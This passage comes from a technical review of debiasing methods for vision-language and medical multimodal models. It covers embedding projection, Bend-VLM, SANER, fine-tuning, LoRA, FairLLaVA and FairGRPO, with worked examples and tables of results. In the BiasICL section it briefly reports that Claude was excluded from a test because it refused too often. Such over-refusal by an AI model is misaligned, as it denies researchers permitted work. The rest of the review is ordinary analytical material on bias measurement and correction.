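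$$P\mathbf{q}=\mathbf{q}-(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{q})\,\mathbf{v},\qquad P=I-\mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^\top$$

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, with "a photo of a woman" at (0.96, 0.28) and "a photo of a man" at (−0.96, 0.28). Their difference is (1.92, 0), so $\mathbf{v}$ is (1, 0). If "a photo of a nurse" is at (0.28, 0.96), projection leaves (0, 0.96), or (0, 1) after rescaling to length 1. The table shows how similar the query is to two texts and two invented photographs.

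| | Embedding | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a woman" | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| "a photo of a man" | (−0.96, 0.28) | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Photo of a female nurse | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Photo of a male nurse | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.35 | 0.60 |

The query is now equally similar to both texts, but it is still more similar to the female nurse's photo, which also has the higher second number. In *BendVLM*, Gerych, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that projection does not generally make a query equally similar to images of different groups. When they searched FairFace for negative words such as "delinquent", projection lowered gender skew from 0.300 to 0.155 in a larger version of CLIP but raised it from 0.338 to 0.520 in a smaller one.

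Projection can also remove too much. Chuang and colleagues, who proposed it for CLIP in 2023, removed everything along the embeddings of the gendered prompts, not just the difference between them. In the two-number example, this would delete the whole query. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, so most of the query survives. But if the prompts are "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", the method also removes some of the meaning of "doctor", as Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*.

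Projection can erase a gender the user asked for. *SANER* tested this with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that uses CLIP's text encoder to process prompts. With the original encoder, every image matched the gender in the prompt. After projection, 58% of images matched when the prompt specified a woman, and 79% when it specified a man. Developers can avoid this by skipping the correction when a query mentions gender.

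### Adapting the correction to each query

The difference between "male nurse" and "female nurse" may not point in the same direction as the difference between "baby boy" and "baby girl", so Bend-VLM, a method from Gerych and colleagues, calculates new directions for each query. A small language model writes gendered versions of the query, and the method projects out the directions that separate these versions from the original, along with some general gender directions.

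A second step deals with the bias that projection leaves behind. From a set of photographs with gender labels, Bend-VLM takes the 100 images of men and the 100 images of women that best match the query. It then makes the smallest change that leaves the query equally similar, on average, to both sets. If $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is the difference between the two sets' average embeddings and $\mathbf{z}$ is the query after the first step, the new query before rescaling is

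$$\mathbf{z}^*=\mathbf{z}-\frac{\boldsymbol{\delta}\cdot\mathbf{z}}{\boldsymbol{\delta}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}}\,\boldsymbol{\delta}$$

This is another projection, but its direction comes from images instead of text. In the example, if we use the two nurses' photos as the averages, the resulting query has a similarity of 0.71 to both.

On the FairFace searches where projection had raised gender skew to 0.520, Bend-VLM lowered it to 0.080. The labelled photographs came from the same dataset as the test images, so the method may do less well on a different kind of photo collection. Correcting for gender also raised racial skew in hair-colour searches by 25–38%, depending on the measure. Racial skew did not rise when Gerych and colleagues used only the second step, which suggests the text-based projection caused the increase.

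### Training a small addition to the model

*SANER* avoids demographic labels by editing captions. It turns "A woman is eating salad" into "A person is eating salad" and writes versions with "woman" and "man". It then trains a small layer on top of the frozen text encoder to make the neutral caption equally similar to the two gendered ones. Other loss terms keep the original captions close to their old embeddings and to their images, so captions that specify a gender keep that information. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, fell from 65.4% to 65.2%.

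Pang, Qiao and colleagues, in *CABIN*, treat a demographic attribute as a confounder, something that affects both the image and the model's prediction. They train a small network on 10 million image-text pairs to convert text embeddings into image embeddings. The converted versions of "male nurse" and "female nurse" give a gender direction, which the method removes from each image's embedding to get $\tilde{X}$. It then averages the predictions $Y$ over the groups $a$, weighted by each group's share of the test data:

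$$P(Y\mid \text{set}(X))=\sum_a P(Y\mid\tilde{X},a)\,P(a)$$

As the paper describes it, this causal adjustment seems to have no effect. The model receives the same image embedding and the same texts whatever the value of $a$, so every term in the average contains the same prediction. The benefit would then come from the projection.

On the FACET photographs, CABIN reduced gender skew from 0.35 to 0.13, while two other trained methods reduced it to 0.18 and 0.21. With CABIN, accuracy fell from 52.2% to 51.8%. The skew score used here measures which groups the model classifies confidently, so these figures are not comparable with those for image search. Pang and colleagues did not test ordinary projection, which would have shown whether the extra network helps.

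### Limiting the loss of meaning

Lian and colleagues remove only part of the gender component, to preserve more of the query's meaning. Let $p$ be the length of the query's gender component and $n$ the length of the rest, with $p^2+n^2=1$. If the corrected query keeps a gender component of length $\alpha$, the loss of meaning is one minus its similarity to the original:

$$V(\alpha)=1-\alpha p-n\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}$$

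Full projection sets $\alpha$ to zero and has a loss of $1-n$. The new method chooses the point where the share of the gender component that remains equals the share of this maximum loss:

$$\frac{\alpha}{p}=\frac{V(\alpha)}{1-n}$$

This equation has an exact solution, so the method needs no training. For the nurse query, where $p$ is 0.28 and $n$ is 0.96, the solution keeps 39% of the gender component and reduces the loss from 0.04 to about 0.015. When $p$ is small, the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the amount removed, so the share $x$ of the gender component that the method keeps satisfies $x=(1-x)^2$, which gives about 38% for any such query.

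Lian and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the similarity between an image and a text can change. If both embeddings had a loss of 0.015, their similarity could change by up to 0.35, enough to reorder the results in the nurse example. They acknowledge that their guarantee concerns the geometry of the embeddings and does not directly protect accuracy.

In image search on the Flickr30K photo collection, the correction reduced gender skew in a large version of CLIP from 20.3 to 11.8 (values multiplied by 100), while projection reduced it to 14.1. The right image appeared in the top five results 90.4% of the time with the correction, compared with 91.0% for the original model and 84.4% for projection. Part of the advantage came from correcting both images and text, since correcting only the text left skew at 13.3.

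Weakening an association hardly changed the differences in accuracy between groups, as in the thought experiment about northerners and southerners. On FACET, the average gap between men's and women's true positive rates fell only from 8.9 to 8.3 percentage points.

### DeBiasLens compared with simpler methods

An and colleagues compare DeBiasLens with several of these methods on the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. The table gives gender skew, multiplied by 100, in the top 1,000 faces from FairFace. The learned prefix is a set of trained embeddings added to the start of each query.

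| Method | Adjectives | Occupations | Activities | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 21.9 | 33.5 | 19.8 | 32.5 |
| Learned prefix | 11.9 | 29.8 | 19.3 | 28.7 |
| Projection | 15.4 | 37.4 | 15.0 | 52.0 |
| Bend-VLM | 10.8 | 10.2 | 9.8 | 9.1 |
| SANER | 8.9 | 14.5 | 7.7 | – |
| DeBiasLens, image encoder | 14.2 | 21.5 | 20.0 | 18.3 |
| DeBiasLens, text encoder | 7.1 | 16.2 | 14.2 | 8.1 |
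| DeBiasLens, both encoders | 11.1 | 19.4 | 18.0 | 10.3 |

DeBiasLens on the text encoder did best for adjectives and stereotypes, Bend-VLM for occupations and SANER for activities. Bend-VLM was the most consistent, averaging 10.0 across the four columns, compared with 11.4 for DeBiasLens on the text encoder. DeBiasLens on the image encoder did worse than Bend-VLM and SANER on every type of query they were tested on. Switching off random features in that encoder had worked about as well as switching off gender features.

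Small differences in this table may not mean much, because it has no error margins and the figures come from different experiments. An and colleagues reran the original model, the learned prefix and Bend-VLM, but the numbers for projection and SANER match those in earlier papers. For example, projection's stereotype score of 52.0 matches the result from Gerych and colleagues, who retrieved 500 images per query instead of 1,000. The table also doesn't show how much each method damaged search quality.

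Results on PATA, a collection of more varied photographs, also favour SANER, although the two methods' results come from separate papers. SANER reduced skew from 18.7 to 9.5 for occupations and from 10.7 to 3.3 for activities. DeBiasLens reduced it from 19.9 to 13.3 for occupations but raised it from 10.2 to 11.9 for activities.

The methods also need different information. Projection needs only a few prompts, and SANER needs captions and lists of gendered words. Bend-VLM and DeBiasLens both need images or texts with demographic labels, so using an explanation did not remove the need to collect labels in this comparison.

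### Worked examples in the prompt

Users of a closed generative model cannot edit its embeddings, but they can show it examples with the correct answers before asking about a new image. This is called *in-context learning*. *BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025) tested how the choice of examples affects different groups, using GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024.

One task was to decide whether a skin lesion was malignant. The researchers had 415 images with biopsy results, split almost equally between light and dark skin, and kept 104 for testing. The other task was to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. For this they used 400 patients for examples and 100 for testing, half of them women.

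The models learned the rate of disease from the examples, so they gave more positive answers when more of the examples were positive. They also learned different rates for different groups. When malignancy was more common among the examples from one skin-tone group, the models predicted it more often for new patients in that group. The resulting difference reached 30 percentage points between skin-tone groups for skin lesions, but only about 10 points between men and women for X-rays.

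Xu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on how well a model can recognise the group. The models identified skin tone accurately from photographs but were much worse at identifying patients' sex from X-rays. The two tasks also differ in other ways, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

A developer could try using this effect as a correction by adding positive examples for a group whose disease the model often misses. This would probably work like lowering the threshold for that group, but the study did not test it.

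Balancing the examples so that both groups had the same rate of malignancy did not guarantee similar predictions. With no examples, GPT-4o predicted malignancy about equally often for light and dark skin. With balanced examples, it predicted malignancy about 10 percentage points more often for dark skin. Gemini had a difference of about 20 points in the same direction with no examples, and balanced examples reduced it slightly. For X-rays, balanced examples did not create a clear difference between men and women in either model's predictions. The researchers left Claude out of this test because it refused too often.

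Examples also raised GPT-4o's F1 score for patients with dark skin and lowered it for those with light skin, whichever group the examples came from. But each group had only 52 test images, about 13 of them malignant, so a difference of 10 points is about five images. The researchers repeated each test three times with different examples, but that does not remove the uncertainty from having so few patients.

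Fairness-Aware Demonstration Selection, a method from November 2025, chooses medical examples that are balanced across demographic groups and similar to the current case. GPT-4o's results suggest that developers using such a method should still check each group's error rates.

### Attribution compared with simpler corrections for captions

*Adaptive Logit Adjustment for Debiasing Multimodal Language Models* (Jung, Chai and Wang, 2026) uses attribution to correct what a generative model writes. It applies integrated gradients to a text classifier to score how strongly each word or word piece signals gender. As the model writes a description, the method changes the probabilities of the high-scoring words. One version steers the text towards the gender that an image classifier detects, and the other steers it towards neutral wording.

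The test applied the method to descriptions of 15,623 photographs from FACET. The error score combines the overall rate of wrong genders with the difference in that rate between men and women. For LLaVA-1.5, the score was 6.9 originally, 6.7 with the gender-matching version and 6.0 with the neutral version. VDD, a method that subtracts the preferences the model shows when given a meaningless image, scored 6.1 without using attribution or any information about gender. The difference between 6.0 and 6.1 is well within the margin of error. Adding the detected gender to the prompt raised the score to 12.8.

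The neutral version did much better on Qwen2.5-VL, cutting the score from 2.11 to 0.03. But neutral wording never counts as an error in this score, so a simple rule that replaced "he" and "she" with "the person" could do about as well. Jung and colleagues did not test such a rule. Attribution might still help find gendered words that a fixed list would miss.

### The missing comparison

These studies compare whole methods, which differ in their training data, their use of labels, how strongly they edit the model and which encoder they change. When DeBiasLens beats projection, the cause may be its named features or any of these other differences.

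A better test would change only where the removed direction comes from. Researchers could take one text encoder and remove a single direction from each query. The direction would come from a sparse autoencoder's gender feature, a pair of gendered prompts, a classifier trained on the same labels, or a random choice. The researchers would adjust the strength of each edit until all four versions found the right image equally often, then compare gender skew on new queries. If the autoencoder's feature left the least skew, the explanation would have improved the correction.

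Explanations might also help developers predict side effects. A developer who sees that age and gender features overlap in DeBiasLens could predict that correcting for age will change gender skew. Bend-VLM's effect on racial skew shows why such predictions would be useful. Researchers could test this idea by using the features to predict which other disparities a correction will change, then measuring them.

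## What does retraining achieve, and what does it cost?

Developers who can change a model's weights can retrain it to reduce group disparities. In a comparison on five VLMs, full fine-tuning removed about 55% of the measured gender bias, while instructions in the prompt removed about 15%. Fine-tuning also made the models worse at most general tasks. In medicine, retraining has narrowed some gaps between groups and widened others. Computing time is often a small part of what retraining requires. Developers also need access to the weights and often extra labels, and they have to repeat the process for each new model.

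### Retraining and prompting on the same models

In *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2024) showed models photographs of men and women and asked whether each person had a certain personality trait or skill, or would suit a certain occupation. The models could answer yes, no or unsure. The team had removed photographs that revealed someone's job, so "unsure" was the sensible answer. They counted a trait, skill or occupation as biased if the average probability of "yes" differed significantly between men and women.

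They then tried five corrections on five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters:

- **Full fine-tuning** adjusts all the weights in the main layers of the model's language part.
- **Low-rank adaptation (LoRA)** keeps each weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product the model adds to it, giving $W'=W+BA$. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, the version used here trains about 1 million numbers instead of 16.8 million. Developers can switch these *adapters* off again.
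- **Prompt tuning** trains 20 embeddings that go in front of the image and question. The model's own weights stay frozen.
- **Pruning** deletes parts of the network that matter a lot for bias and little for general ability.
- **Debiasing instructions** are hand-written sentences telling the model not to judge people by race, gender, age or appearance.

All except the instructions use the same loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce:

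$$\mathcal{L}=|p(\text{yes})-0.5|+|p(\text{no})-0.5|$$

A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 0.7. The loss is zero when the two probabilities are equal. Computing the loss doesn't require gender labels, because it pushes the model towards the same answer for everyone.

The loss also discourages "unsure", even though it is the best answer. Girrbach and colleagues chose this loss because many models already rarely gave "unsure" much probability. In the examples they show, the trained model spread its probability over all three options. They suggest this is because the order of the options varied, so the model learned to treat the answer letters alike. If so, the training could also make a model less decisive on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

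For pruning, the team estimated how much each weight $w$ matters to a loss:

$$I(w)=\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\,w\right|$$

They calculated this once for the bias loss and once for errors on the general test MME, then deleted the parts with the lowest $I^{\text{MME}}-I^{\text{bias}}$.

The table gives averages over the five models. The bias columns show the percentage of traits, skills or occupations with a significant gender difference, counting only those left out of training. The other columns show the change in score on three general tests.

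| Method | Biased traits | Biased skills | Biased occupations | MMBench | MME | SEED-Bench-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86% | 48% | 56% | – | – | – |
| Debiasing instructions | 80% | 40% | 41% | −11% | −3% | −4% |
| LoRA | 56% | 22% | 38% | −10% | −14% | −5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 38% | 18% | 29% | −24% | −17% | −14% |
| Prompt tuning | 14% | 2% | 15% | −59% | −57% | −22% |
| Pruning, 10% removed | 54% | 40% | 33% | −35% | −17% | −19% |
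| Pruning, 50% removed | 42% | 28% | 31% | −92% | −51% | −73% |

Prompt tuning removed the most bias but badly damaged the models. Their average MME score fell from 1,774 to 762 out of 2,800. MME has two yes/no questions about each image, one where the correct answer is yes and one where it is no, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 700.

Pruning did not target bias precisely either. The share of biased traits rose from 54% with a tenth of the network removed to 62% with a fifth removed, then fell to 30% with two-fifths removed. Pruning's MME scores may also be inflated, since the team used MME to decide which parts to keep.

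Girrbach and colleagues recommend LoRA for a cautious correction and full fine-tuning for a stronger one. Instructions lowered the MMBench score about as much as LoRA did. A developer could avoid some of this loss by adding the instruction, or switching on the LoRA adapter, only for questions about people.

The effect of fine-tuning differed greatly between models, which the averages don't show. In InternVL2-8B, the most biased of the five, fine-tuning halved the share of biased traits and removed almost all the bias about skills and occupations. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the least biased, fine-tuning increased bias, and full fine-tuning increased it more than LoRA did.

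The bias measure also counts statistically significant differences without considering their size. If training moves every probability close to 0.5, the answers vary less, and even a tiny difference between men and women can be significant. The table may therefore understate how much fine-tuning reduced bias. It also doesn't show whether the models became more accurate for either gender, because none of the questions had a right answer that depended on the person.

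### Where DeBiasLens stands on this test

An and colleagues tested DeBiasLens, which switches off gender features inside a frozen model, on the same benchmark. They also measured the resources each method requires. The trained parameter counts match InternVL2-8B.

| Method | Trained parameters (millions) | Training (GPU-hours) | Time per query (ms) | Trade-off score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 6,980 | 0.02 | 310 | 1.29 |
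| LoRA | 302 | 0.32 | 311 | 1.30 |
| Prompt tuning | 0.08 | 1.72 | 361 | 0.92 |
| Pruning, 5% removed | – | 0.00 | 355 | 1.53 |
| Debiasing instructions | – | 0.00 | 317 | 1.35 |
| DeBiasLens, standard setting | 16.8 | 1.42 | 320 | 1.54 |
| DeBiasLens, full strength | 16.8 | 1.42 | 316 | 1.60 |

The trade-off score goes up as bias falls, and any loss of general ability is subtracted from it. DeBiasLens has the highest score, though light pruning scores nearly as high as DeBiasLens in its standard setting. Plain instructions score higher than either kind of fine-tuning, which contradicts the recommendation from Girrbach and colleagues.

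The ranking depends on how much weight the score gives each goal. DeBiasLens scores best at full strength, but at that setting InternVL2 lost a quarter of its reasoning score on MME, so a developer who cared more about reasoning would choose differently. Fine-tuning seems to have reduced InternVL2's bias more than DeBiasLens did. DeBiasLens reduced the share of questions with a gender difference by 40–50%, whereas fine-tuning removed about half of the bias for traits and nearly all of it for skills and occupations.

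### Training a model to reveal less about patients

In *FairLLaVA*, Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026) retrained a model to reduce a performance disparity. The model writes the findings section of chest X-ray reports, and they wanted the reports to be equally good for patients of every race, age group and gender. They suspected that the model used demographic information as a shortcut, so they trained it to encode less of it internally.

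The method trains LoRA adapters alongside a small classifier, $\phi$. At each step, the classifier learns to predict a patient's group $a$ from the report model's internal activity $h$. The method then holds the classifier fixed and adjusts the adapters to reduce this penalty over a batch of $B$ patients:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DIM}}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i}\log\phi(a_i\mid h_i)-\frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\log\phi(a_i\mid h_j)$$

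The first term measures how well the activity for patient $i$ predicts that patient's group. The second measures how well other patients' activity predicts patient $i$'s group. If the activity contains no information about group, the two terms are equal and the penalty is zero.

Suppose half the patients are women and the classifier always gives the correct gender a probability of 0.9. The first term is log 0.9, or about −0.11. Among the other patients, half have the same gender and half do not, so the second term is the average of log 0.9 and log 0.1, or about −1.20. The penalty is therefore 1.10. If training reduces the classifier's confidence to 0.6, the penalty falls to 0.20. The full loss also includes the ordinary penalty for writing a poor report, which discourages the model from discarding useful medical information.

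Training the classifier together with the model seems to help slightly. In a test that corrected for age alone, the reports scored 34.1 with joint training and 33.1 with a classifier that was trained beforehand and then frozen. These are GREEN scores, which are out of 100 and based on a language model's count of clinically important errors. An adversarial baseline that also used a pretrained classifier scored 9.4, apparently because the model lost much of its medical knowledge.

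The next table compares FairLLaVA with LLaVA-Rad, an existing model of similar design, on the MIMIC dataset. RadGraph measures how well the findings in a report match those in the radiologist's report. Each gap is the difference between the best and worst groups.

| Score and model | Race gap | Age gap | Gender gap | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadGraph, LLaVA-Rad | 6.2 | 20.0 | 2.2 | 29.8 |
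| RadGraph, FairLLaVA | 3.5 | 5.6 | 0.5 | 28.5 |
| GREEN, LLaVA-Rad | 8.0 | 16.9 | 2.3 | 35.8 |
| GREEN, FairLLaVA | 10.0 | 12.3 | 1.8 | 34.3 |

Five of the six gaps narrowed, but the overall scores fell by 1.3 and 1.5 points. The race gap in GREEN grew, although it shrank from 6.3 to 4.8 when the team compared races only within the same age group and gender. FairLLaVA made little difference on the Spanish dataset PadChest, where the age gap in GREEN was 31.5 for LLaVA-Rad and 30.5 for FairLLaVA.

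The gaps are uncertain because some groups are small. An analysis of 2,000 test cases included 1,381 white patients but only 77 Asian and 51 Hispanic patients, and the youngest age group had 87 patients. The correction may also narrow gaps by levelling down. If the youngest patients had the best reports before the correction, making their reports worse could close much of the age gap while hardly changing the overall score.

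The paper's main results use an "equity-scaled" score, which divides the overall score by one plus the gap, so even a small gap lowers it sharply. A model with an overall score of 34 and a gap of 1 gets 17, the same as a model with an overall score of 17 and no gap. Bhosale and colleagues acknowledge that the score varies widely when they resample the test data, and advise reading it with its confidence interval.

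Their explanation for the improvement is also open to doubt, because a smaller gap after training does not prove that a demographic shortcut caused the original one. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues found that deleting racial information from frozen image encoders barely changed the race gap in AUC. Report writing is a different task, so both results can be right.

### Giving small and difficult groups more weight

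*FairGRPO* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, 2025) changes how a model learns from its own attempts at a diagnosis. It builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. For each medical image, the model writes several responses, each with reasoning and a diagnosis. A correct diagnosis gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. GRPO compares each reward with the average for that image, then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely.

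Large groups dominate this process because they supply most of the images. FairGRPO therefore divides the learning signal by a factor that grows with the group's size $N$ and its average reward $\bar r$:

$$T=\sqrt{N}\,\bar r$$

Suppose a batch contains 400 images from one age group, of which the model diagnoses 80% correctly, and 100 from another, of which it diagnoses 50% correctly. Each group's factor is the square root of its size times its accuracy. The factors are 20 × 0.8 = 16 and 10 × 0.5 = 5, so each image from the smaller group counts 16/5 = 3.2 times as much. FairGRPO applies a similar factor to each type of medical data. However, if every response to an image is wrong, all the rewards equal their average and the model learns nothing from that image, whatever its weight. The method may therefore help least with the hardest cases.

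The team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and MedGemma-4B on seven datasets of X-rays, CT scans, skin photographs, mammograms and ultrasound images. The precision gap is the difference between groups in the share of positive diagnoses that are correct.

| Model and training | Precision gap | Equal opportunity gap | F1 gap | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GRPO | 11.4 | 9.1 | 0.097 | 80.5% | 0.255 |
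| Qwen, FairGRPO | 16.8 | 5.5 | 0.045 | 80.8% | 0.265 |
| MedGemma, GRPO | 22.4 | 6.5 | 0.080 | 80.0% | 0.312 |
| MedGemma, FairGRPO | 11.7 | 6.7 | 0.072 | 81.8% | 0.322 |
| MedGemma, FairGRPO without labels | 25.2 | 11.6 | 0.107 | 79.2% | 0.351 |

FairGRPO narrowed the F1 gap in both models without lowering overall performance. It also narrowed Qwen's equal opportunity gap but widened its precision gap. For MedGemma, it nearly halved the precision gap and hardly changed the equal opportunity gap.

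The version in the last row needs no demographic labels because it groups images by the pattern of rewards the model's responses receive. It had the highest F1 score but also the largest precision and equal opportunity gaps of any MedGemma training run in the study, probably because images of similar difficulty do not correspond to demographic groups.

The paper's abstract reports a 27.2% improvement in the precision gap and a 12.49% improvement in F1, but no single model achieved both. The first figure comes from MedGemma trained with labels, and the second matches MedGemma trained without them.

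The averages also give each dataset equal weight, so 362 ultrasound samples count as much as 212,000 chest X-rays. The main comparison includes only reinforcement learning methods, not the models before training. It shows that FairGRPO can be fairer than ordinary GRPO, but not how much either method changed the original disparities.

### Training on the regions that experts mark

An explanation can also guide retraining. *On the Interplay of Human-AI Alignment, Fairness, and Performance Trade-offs* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used *attention maps*, which show the parts of an X-ray that a model links most strongly to the name of a disease. Experts had marked the relevant regions on some training images, and the researchers added a penalty that falls as the model's attention overlaps more with these regions. They hoped this would discourage the model from relying on irrelevant patterns.

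They trained models to detect edema (excess fluid in the lungs), nodules and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), then tested them on X-rays from other sources. The table gives gaps in percentage points.

| Condition and groups | Detection gap, ordinary | Detection gap, guided | AUC gap, ordinary | AUC gap, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edema, age | 3.9 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Edema, sex | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
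| Nodules, age | 38.3 | 28.5 | 10.5 | 11.4 |
| Nodules, sex | 12.9 | 9.6 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| Pleural effusion, age | 17.4 | 11.3 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Pleural effusion, sex | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

All six detection gaps shrank, but only three of the six AUC gaps did. Some of the benefit may therefore come from shifting each group's scores relative to the threshold, without making the model's ability to rank sick patients above healthy ones more equal across groups. The nodule results are imprecise because that test set has only 247 images.

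Luo and colleagues say that guidance reduced fairness gaps in 27 of 30 comparisons. Six of the 30 concern the *hit rate*, which measures how well attention matches the marked regions and is not a fairness gap. In their results, 18 of the 24 fairness gaps shrank. Overall performance improved for all three conditions.

In a control experiment, the researchers trained the model to attend to random regions. The gaps between men and women also shrank, but performance fell. The experts' markings therefore seem to have helped the model stay accurate, while the smaller gaps may come partly from disturbing its usual attention. Even after training on the markings, the hit rate was only 14–24%. Fairness improved until the number of guided images reached 75% of the ordinary training set, then got worse at 100%.

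### Computing costs

Fine-tuning can be very quick when the model only has to unlearn an association. An and colleagues measured 0.02 GPU-hours, or about 72 seconds, for full fine-tuning and about 85 minutes for DeBiasLens. Full fine-tuning was probably quick because this kind of training stops once the loss stays low for ten steps. But full fine-tuning needs a lot of memory. At two bytes per number, 7 billion weights take up 14 gigabytes, and the gradients that training calculates for them take up another 14. LoRA needs far less memory for gradients.

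Training a medical model takes much longer. FairLLaVA used eight GPUs for 17 hours on MIMIC, or 136 GPU-hours, and for 4 hours on PadChest. Most of this time went into learning to write reports, since the demographic classifier adds only about 57,000 parameters. Dai and colleagues used four H200 GPUs and found that their reweighting added negligible time. Luo and colleagues used a single H100. A fairness penalty therefore adds little training time if someone is about to train a model anyway, but adding one to a finished model would require a whole training run.

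Corrections to a frozen model often require extra computing for each query, whereas a fine-tuned model needs about as much per query as it did before fine-tuning. DeBiasLens took about 3% longer per query at its standard setting, and debiasing instructions about 2% longer. These differences are too small to trust, because DeBiasLens ran slightly faster at full strength even though the amount of computing was the same.

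Written reasoning and repeated calls take much more compute. A generative model that writes 150 tokens of reasoning before a one-word answer runs about 150 extra steps. The sub-question method of Wu and colleagues needs at least two calls to the tested model per image. Causal Front Door Prompting needs 25 calls per question even at small settings.

Which method takes less compute time depends on how many questions the model will answer. At 0.31 seconds per call, 24 extra calls add about 7.5 seconds per question. LoRA training took 0.32 GPU-hours, or 1,152 seconds, so the extra calls would take longer than training after about 155 questions. A debiasing instruction adds 6 milliseconds per question, so it would take nearly 200,000 questions to reach the same total.

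### Labels, access and repetition

Retraining does not always need more demographic labels than correcting a frozen model. The loss used by Girrbach and colleagues needs them only to measure the result. DeBiasLens needs them to choose its features. FairLLaVA needs them during training but not when the model is in use. Bhosale and colleagues suggest filling in missing labels with existing software, which identified patients in MIMIC with an AUC of 0.95 for sex and 0.89 for race. The correction could be weaker for patients whom the software often misclassifies. Guided attention needs no demographic labels for training, but it needs experts to mark X-rays.

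Closed models are a greater obstacle. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples, but a method like FairLLaVA also requires access to the model's internal activity and the ability to add a penalty to the training objective. DeBiasLens and activation steering require access to the network too. Users of a closed model can always change the prompt or the final outputs, but they can't count on being able to change anything else.

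Developers have to repeat most corrections when the model changes. An adapter works only with the model it was trained with, and a sparse autoencoder works only with one encoder. Bhosale and colleagues trained a separate model for each dataset and chose different penalty weights each time. A fairness instruction is easy to copy to a new model, but its effect can reverse, so developers still have to retest it.

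Retraining may have an advantage when users word their questions differently. *FairVLM*, a 2026 study of models that outline structures in medical images, trained them on several wordings of each prompt and penalised differences between groups. It reports that one measure of demographic disparity fell by more than 65%, and that performance dropped by less than 0.5% when the wording changed. By contrast, the effect of a fairness instruction on Llama depended on whether the question was about who had a job or whom to hire.

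### Direct comparisons that are missing

The studies by Girrbach et al. and An et al. compare retrained models with corrected frozen models on the same questions. Both use this benchmark only to measure associations with gender, and neither tests written reasoning. Their results do not show which approach would help a model find disease equally well in every group.

The medical studies do not answer that question either. Bhosale and colleagues compare FairLLaVA with other training methods and with unmodified models, but not with fairness rules or steering. Dai and colleagues compare only forms of reinforcement learning. Chiang and colleagues tested both a fairness prompt and a trained penalty for depression assessment, but the trained classifiers gave everyone the same answer.

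The study of Direct Steering Optimization compared the method with a fairness prompt and two other steering methods, but not with fine-tuning. The method only rescales and shifts the activity after the normalisation steps, so a developer could get the same result by changing the weights of those steps and adding an offset. This kind of steering therefore amounts to fine-tuning a very small part of the model. Comparing it with LoRA, using the same 600 training examples and at the same accuracy on questions with a clear answer, would show whether changing so few numbers limits how much bias the method can remove.
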